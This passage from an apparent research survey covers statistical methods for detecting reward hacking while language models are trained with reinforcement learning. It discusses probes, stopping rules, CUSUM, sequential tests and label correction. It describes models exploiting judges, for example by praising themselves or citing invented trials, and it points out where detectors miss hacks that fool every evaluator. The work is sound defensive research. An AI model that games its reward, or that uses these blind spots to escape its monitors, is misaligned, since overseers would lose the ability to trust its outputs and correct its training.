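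But only two of the ten negative cases came from the model trained on exploits, so the test mostly distinguished that model from one trained on unrelated data. The training was also supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared a detector in advance instead. They had another language model write examples of hacking and of honest solutions, ran GPT-OSS-20B on this text, and trained a small network to recognise hacking from GPT-OSS-20B's hidden representations. They froze the detector and applied it to a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to hack during 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

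The detector had a 99.5% chance of scoring a random hacking token above a random honest one. Among 553 responses, it flagged every hacked one and 14 labeled honest, though ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit. The 99.5% figure excludes passages in which the model only considered cheating, which are probably the hardest to classify.

This detector could be ready before hacking starts, but the experiment tested it on only one later checkpoint, when hacking was already frequent. The written examples also showed exploits the researchers knew the environment allowed.

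### Stopping when evaluation scores fall

A simpler approach is to test the policy regularly on a separate benchmark and stop training when the score falls. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a run after two consecutive declines and keeps the best checkpoint. This rule needs a partial oracle, because the benchmark must measure something close to the true reward.

A test of the rule used a simulator of a shared computing cluster. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement-learning runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it kept rising. The rule stopped 99.3% of the hacking runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were hacking. A rule that stopped when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3%, because the loss levelled off in healthy runs too.

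The paper gives a false-alarm rate of 1.5% for healthy reinforcement-learning runs. But a rule that stopped every reinforcement-learning run scored only 64.5% on the same measure, rather than 100%, which suggests that the measure also counts other kinds of jobs. Correcting for this gives a rate of about 2.3%, which is still low.

The rule became less reliable as noise in the scores increased, and it missed 30% of hacking runs at the highest noise level tested. Requiring two declines also delays the alarm. If the benchmark is run after every 15% of training and the policy's quality peaks at 60%, the declines appear at 75% and 90%, so the alarm comes when training is nearly over. Testing more often shortens the delay but uses more compute.

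The simulated curves suit the rule because quality falls after every onset and, in healthy runs, falls only through noise. If quality only levelled off after onset, the rule would have no steady decline to detect. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on real training records.

The choice of benchmark could matter even more than the rule. In CHERRL, the VerInstruct policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, while a policy trained without the bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language model, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the unbiased one 8.5, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard might have seen no reason to stop training.

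### From planted flaws to real runs

Onset is harder to define in practice than in experiments with a planted bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical training run with no planted flaw. A separate gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell while the proxy rose to 72%. At the peak, the proxy was already 29 points above the gold score. A threshold on the reward gap would therefore have to catch the harmful increase without flagging the large gap that existed while the policy was still improving.

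Real judges also have several biases at once, and a policy may exploit many of them a little. CHERRL planted one bias per run and used a single small policy. *SimHack* covered models with up to 4 billion parameters and two coding loopholes. Larger models may find exploits sooner, use subtler ones or write down less of their reasoning, so the delays measured in these studies may not apply to them.

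Detectors can also do worse on longer tasks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined examples of hacking from eleven public datasets and tested six language models as judges on six of those datasets. The best model had a 96.2% chance of ranking a hack as more suspicious than an honest response. But on the two datasets of long tasks with tools, the four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate, and the share of hacks they caught fell by about 25 percentage points. These two datasets differ from the others in several ways, so length may not be the cause.

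Training a detector on known hacks didn't reliably improve its performance on new datasets. Quan and colleagues held out each of six datasets in turn and trained a small model on the others. The model got better at ranking hacks above honest responses on five of the held-out datasets, but on the sixth its chance of ranking them correctly fell from 87% to 73%. *RH-Detect* evaluates transcripts separately, so it doesn't test whether a detector can find the onset of hacking.

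Nobody appears to have compared confidence-based, distributional and disagreement-based estimators on the same language-model training runs where the onset of hacking was known. A small test in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) comes closest, but it used an image generator trained on four reward models. Human experts judged that one reward, HPS, caused hacking from step 200. The researchers then checked three statistics on 50 images per checkpoint for one prompt.

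Neither the average reward nor its standard deviation changed clearly at the onset of hacking. KL divergence rose sharply at step 200 for all four rewards, so it didn't show which one was responsible. For HPS, it rose from 9.2 at step 100 to 20.0 at step 200. By step 300 it had fallen to 5.3, lower than before the hacking began, although the hacking had not stopped.

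## How should an alarm be set, and what do a few labels add?

To act on a signal, a developer has to choose a threshold. A low threshold stops healthy runs, while a high one misses some hacking and catches the rest late.

Suppose a monitor takes one reading per training step, scaled so that readings from a clean run average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 2.33, a clean step has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. If hacking raises the average reading to 2, each reading has a 37% chance of crossing the threshold, and the alarm sounds after about three steps. If hacking raises the average only to 1, it sounds after about 11.

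### Testing at every step

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for a test that runs at every step. Over 400 steps without reward hacking, the test produces four false alarms on average. If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 98%.

To keep the chance of any false alarm across the 400 tests at 5%, a Bonferroni correction allows each test a 0.0125% chance of one. This raises the threshold to 3.66, so the developer waits much longer for a real alarm.

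A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, shortens the wait by adding up evidence from successive readings z:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

In a clean run, the sum loses half a point per step on average and keeps returning to zero. If hacking raises the average reading to 1, the sum gains half a point per step until it crosses its own threshold. The CUSUM figures below come from a standard approximation.

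| Rule | Clean runs with a false alarm | Average delay if readings rise to 2 | Average delay if readings rise to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading above 2.33 | 98% | 3 steps | 11 steps |
| Single reading above 3.66 | 5% | 21 steps | 256 steps |
| CUSUM above 7.1 | 5% | 5 steps | 15 steps |

These figures assume independent readings. In real training, a batch of unusually hard problems might push the signal up for 30 steps in a row, and a CUSUM would add all of it together. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) monitors language models that choose among fixed options. It sets each alarm level by simulation rather than by formula, so that at most 5% of streams without a shift trigger the alarm. The choice of signal mattered a great deal in its experiments. A test on the frequencies of predicted labels caught 95% to 99% of changes in label frequency that detectors based on confidence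 and embeddings missed.

### Tests that stay valid at every step

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a test that a developer can check as often as they like. It uses true labels and works as follows:

1. Measure the model's error on labelled source data and calculate an upper confidence bound, U.
2. As labelled data arrive after deployment, calculate a lower confidence bound, L, on the average error so far. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously.
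3. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U plus a tolerance, such as five percentage points.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen δ, however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary confidence bound doesn't guarantee this. When Podkopaev and Ramdas repeatedly recalculated one on simulated data, its false-alarm rate soon exceeded the intended 10%. The tolerance also helps prevent alarms over harmless changes. Among various distortions of handwritten digits, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently harmed the classifier.

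Averaging over the whole history makes the test slow to react to late changes. Suppose a reward model's error is 10% for 300 steps and then jumps to 40%. With a tolerance of five points, the running average passes 15% only at step 360, so even a monitor that measured the error perfectly would be 60 steps late. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does. The guarantee is then that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. A δ of 1% guarantees only 100 steps, so a 400-step run needs a much smaller δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the expected delay of its own change detector is inversely related to the increase in error, so slight hacking takes longer to detect.

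### Replacing the labels with an error estimator

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt this test to data without new labels. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors and use labelled source data to choose a cut-off above which a prediction counts as a flag. Their test rests on an identity:

share flagged with a large error = share flagged − share flagged with a small error

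The first term on the right needs no labels. For the second, they use its value on the source data. Suppose the estimator flags 20% of source examples, 16% with large errors and 4% with small ones. If it later flags 35% of examples, at least 31% have large errors, provided that wrongly flagged examples still make up no more than 4% of the total.

The method can work even with a poor error estimator. In tests with artificial shifts on four datasets, the estimator explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error, but the method still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. On census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

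The false-alarm guarantee fails if wrong flags become more common. Amoukou and colleagues say this would take a shift specifically towards examples with high predicted errors but small actual errors. A policy could cause such a shift without hacking. For example, an estimator trained on short answers may flag the policy's first two-page solutions even if the reward model scores them correctly. Hacking may instead move the policy towards large errors that the estimator doesn't flag, and the guarantee doesn't cover missed errors.

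### Guarantees when the policy adapts

The test with labels is less vulnerable to adaptation. Podkopaev and Ramdas let the data drift over time but assume independent examples, whereas a policy's responses at step 200 depend on what it was rewarded for at step 100. Bounds of this type can usually be restated for such data if someone labels a fresh random sample at every step, because each sample then fairly represents the current policy, regardless of what shaped it.

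Methods that rely on old calibration have no such protection. Amoukou and colleagues' assumption, a simulated alarm level and a CUSUM's clean average all describe earlier data, and may no longer apply once the monitor's flags affect the reward. Even when the flags only stop a run, each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten independent clean runs, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

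### A baseline for honest learning

All these thresholds depend on knowing how the signal behaves when the policy isn't hacking. Experimenters can find this out by removing the loophole and training again. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) does this, and measures how similar the main direction of the weight updates is at steps 20 and 80. The similarity was about 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run. A developer who had only one run and measured 0.6 couldn't tell whether that was low.

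A single clean run isn't enough to set a threshold. If the threshold is the highest reading from one clean run, a second clean run has a 50% chance of exceeding it. If it is the highest reading from n comparable clean runs, the chance for the next one is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% false-alarm rate requires 19 runs. That many extra runs would be too expensive for a frontier model. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs, which took about 9,000 GPU hours, but their models had at most 4 billion parameters. Their simulator generates extra runs with little compute, but it produces no text, so it can't show how KL divergence or disagreement would behave.

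The early part of the same run can also serve as a baseline, and it takes less work to obtain. Wang, Hao and colleagues recommend that a report of when hacking began include a period when the shortcut is rare, a sharp rise in its use, and later evidence that it still earns reward. They also warn against trusting a detecting agent's stated confidence, because one agent gave a confident alert with the wrong onset.

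A baseline measured early in training reflects little honest learning, so developers have to allow for some later change in the signal. They could fit a trend to the signal and monitor departures from it, or raise the alarm's tolerance. Both methods would miss a hack that spreads slowly enough to look like part of the trend. If one is available, a signal that honest learning barely affects is better, such as the change in score when the objects in a puzzle are renamed.

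### Combining signals

A developer with several detectors can raise an alarm when any of them fires or only when all of them do. Suppose two independent detectors each catch 70% of hacking runs and give a false alarm in 5% of clean ones.

| Rule | Hacking runs caught | Clean runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 70% | 5% |
| Either fires | 91% | 9.75% |
| Both fire | 49% | 0.25% |

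In practice, the detectors won't be independent. When a policy learns to reason at length, its KL divergence, its distance from the reference responses and the disagreement between reward models may all rise together. If two detectors each give a false alarm in 5% of clean runs, and such episodes set off both in 4% of clean runs, requiring both to fire only lowers the false alarm rate to 4%. Detectors can also miss the same hacks, since a hack that exploits information no evaluator reads may escape every detector built on those evaluators. When any one detector can raise the alarm, choosing individual false alarm rates that add up to 5% keeps the overall rate at or below 5%, whether or not the detectors are independent.

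Another option is to fit a single score to several signals. Saeed and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict errors from a model's uncertainty, the format of its output and, for their smaller model, the consistency of its answers when the options changed order. They left out distance from the reference data because a score fitted to only two kinds of shift treats distant inputs as wrong, and that rule failed on some other shifts. A score fitted to a few known hacks could similarly flag honest but unfamiliar responses.

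The rule should be stricter if an alarm stops the run, because a false alarm may then waste days. If an alarm only prompts someone to check 60 responses, the developer can let any single detector raise it.

### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Even a small random audit gives an upper bound on the hacking rate. If experts check 60 random responses and find no hacks, the rate is below 5% with about 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 responses with no hacks.

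Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, get more from each human label by combining it with machine labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = machine's estimate on unlabelled data + (human rate − machine rate on labelled data)

Suppose a judge marks 12% of 1,500 responses as bad. In a random sample of 100 other responses, experts mark 20 as bad and the judge marks 13. The corrected estimate is 12 + (20 − 13) = 19%. This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the judge is, because the labelled sample measures the judge's bias. Zhang and colleagues use the estimate in a test like Podkopaev and Ramdas's, with the same kind of guarantee against false alarms.

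The number of labels saved depends on how well the judge's verdicts correlate with the experts'. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled responses per step, a correlation of 0.8 makes each human label worth about 2.5 labels used without the judge, while a correlation of 0.5 makes it worth 1.3. The method uses data from earlier steps to adjust how much it relies on the judge, so if a policy learns to fool the judge, the method becomes less efficient but remains valid. None of the label-free estimators has this property.

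Zhang and colleagues used that ratio of labels in two main tests. In the first, a language model began receiving harder questions at step 200. In the second, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures. The table gives approximate steps.

| Task | True error passes the limit | Alarm with human labels only | Alarm with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |
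| Classifying images | 600 | 800 | 760 |

Machine labels shortened the alarm's delay of 200 to 250 steps by 30 to 40 steps. A better labelling model shortened the delay further, and with GPT-4.1 the alarm on the question-answering task came earlier, at about step 450. A monitor without human labels never raised an alarm on the images.

The delays are long even though the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. With one human label per step, if hacking began at step 200 of a 400-step training run, the run could well finish before the alarm went off. More labels at each step would shorten the delay.

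### Asking for labels when the estimate becomes uncertain

A monitor can also be used to decide when to collect labels. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes IUPM, a method that does this for gradually changing data. IUPM matches each new example to similar examples from the previous step, traces these matches back to the original labelled data, and assigns the new example a mixture of the labels it reaches. If those labels conflict, the estimate is uncertain. Once average uncertainty passes 0.1, people label the most uncertain examples.

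On three artificial datasets, IUPM needed 10 to 15 rounds of labelling, compared with 22 to 35 when it chose examples at random, with similar errors in estimated accuracy. New labels greatly reduced the error, from about 29 percentage points to about 3 on one dataset. IUPM also did well on school portraits from 1936 to 2013, where a classifier trained on photographs from the early 1930s identified students as male or female. The classifier's accuracy dropped between 1966 and 1996, perhaps because male students' hairstyles came to resemble women's from the 1930s. Without new labels, only IUPM's estimates followed the drop.

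IUPM assumes that similar examples from consecutive steps have similar labels, and its worst-case error grows with each step. Reward hacking can easily break this assumption. An answer citing an invented medical trial may look almost identical to an earlier answer citing a real one. IUPM would then carry the earlier answer's "good" label over to the new one, and it would not flag the new answer for expert review because no labels conflicted.

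### Checking a panel against two anchors

Since a panel's scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share, Afrin and Shihab propose measuring it with two anchors, or separate measures of quality. For each of m prompts, they sample two responses and calculate how much the gap between the panel's score and each anchor's score changes from one response to the other. Calling these changes Δ₁ and Δ₂, the estimated variance of the panel's error is

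v = average of (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / 2

Both changes contain the panel's error, and each also contains the error of a different anchor. If the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the panel's, they cancel on average when the two changes are multiplied, leaving the panel's error, including the part its judges share.

The certificate adds a margin for chance:

upper limit = v + 4 · √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

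The 4 comes from the possible range of the scores. Afrin and Shihab tested the certificate on school mathematics problems with 80 pairs and a δ of 2.5%, which gives a margin of about 0.61, while the median estimate of v was only 0.017. The certificate was therefore uninformative for all 855 combinations of settings they tried. Reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would require about 100,000 pairs. One of their anchors was an exact answer checker, which would have been enough to estimate v on its own.

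A bound that adapts to the observed variance of the scores might need far fewer pairs. Podkopaev and Ramdas found such bounds much tighter in their setting than bounds that, like this margin, depend only on the range of the scores. But the certificate covers a fixed distribution of responses, so a developer would have to repeat the audit as the policy changed.

### Choosing which responses to label

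Labelling a random sample of responses gives an unbiased estimate of the current error rate, but most of the labels go to ordinary responses. Labelling the highest-scoring responses finds overrated ones faster, because training favours them. However, it also exaggerates the overall problem, because high-scoring responses are more likely to have been scored too high, even in a run without reward hacking.

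If experts check a larger share of high-scoring responses than of others, a developer can correct the estimated error rate by recording how the sample was chosen and weighting each group by its share of the batch. Suppose experts check 40 of the 100 highest-scoring responses in a batch of 1,000 and find 20 bad, then check 40 of the other 900 and find 2 bad. Pooling the samples gives an estimated error rate of 27.5%, while weighting the groups gives 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%.

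Checking the responses that judges disagree on most introduces a different bias, because it favours ambiguous or difficult cases and tends to miss hacks that fool every judge. It also hasn't clearly improved training. In Afrin and Shihab's pilot, its advantage over random selection was 0.023 on an outside judge's scale, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069.

Developers can also use labels to repair a judge before training begins. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show that random responses from the starting model are a poor choice for labelling. Suppose a judge overrates 1,000 particular responses that together make up 0.1% of the starting model's output. After a million random labels, about 370 of the 1,000 would still be unlabelled, and strong optimisation could exploit them. The paper's method, envelope sampling,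 would have a 95% chance of finding all 1,000 with about 20,000 labels. Each label in this example corrects only the response it is attached to, so a real judge that generalises from corrections should need fewer.

Envelope sampling draws responses from a policy optimised against the uncorrected judge, and keeps the less probable ones more often. On clinical notes and a test of flattery, correcting the judge with labels on these samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with labels on the starting model's responses did not. The theory assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's score, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge usually can't be verified. A developer who wants the current policy's error rate still has to label a random sample of its responses, because the envelope samples show where optimisation against the uncorrected judge leads.
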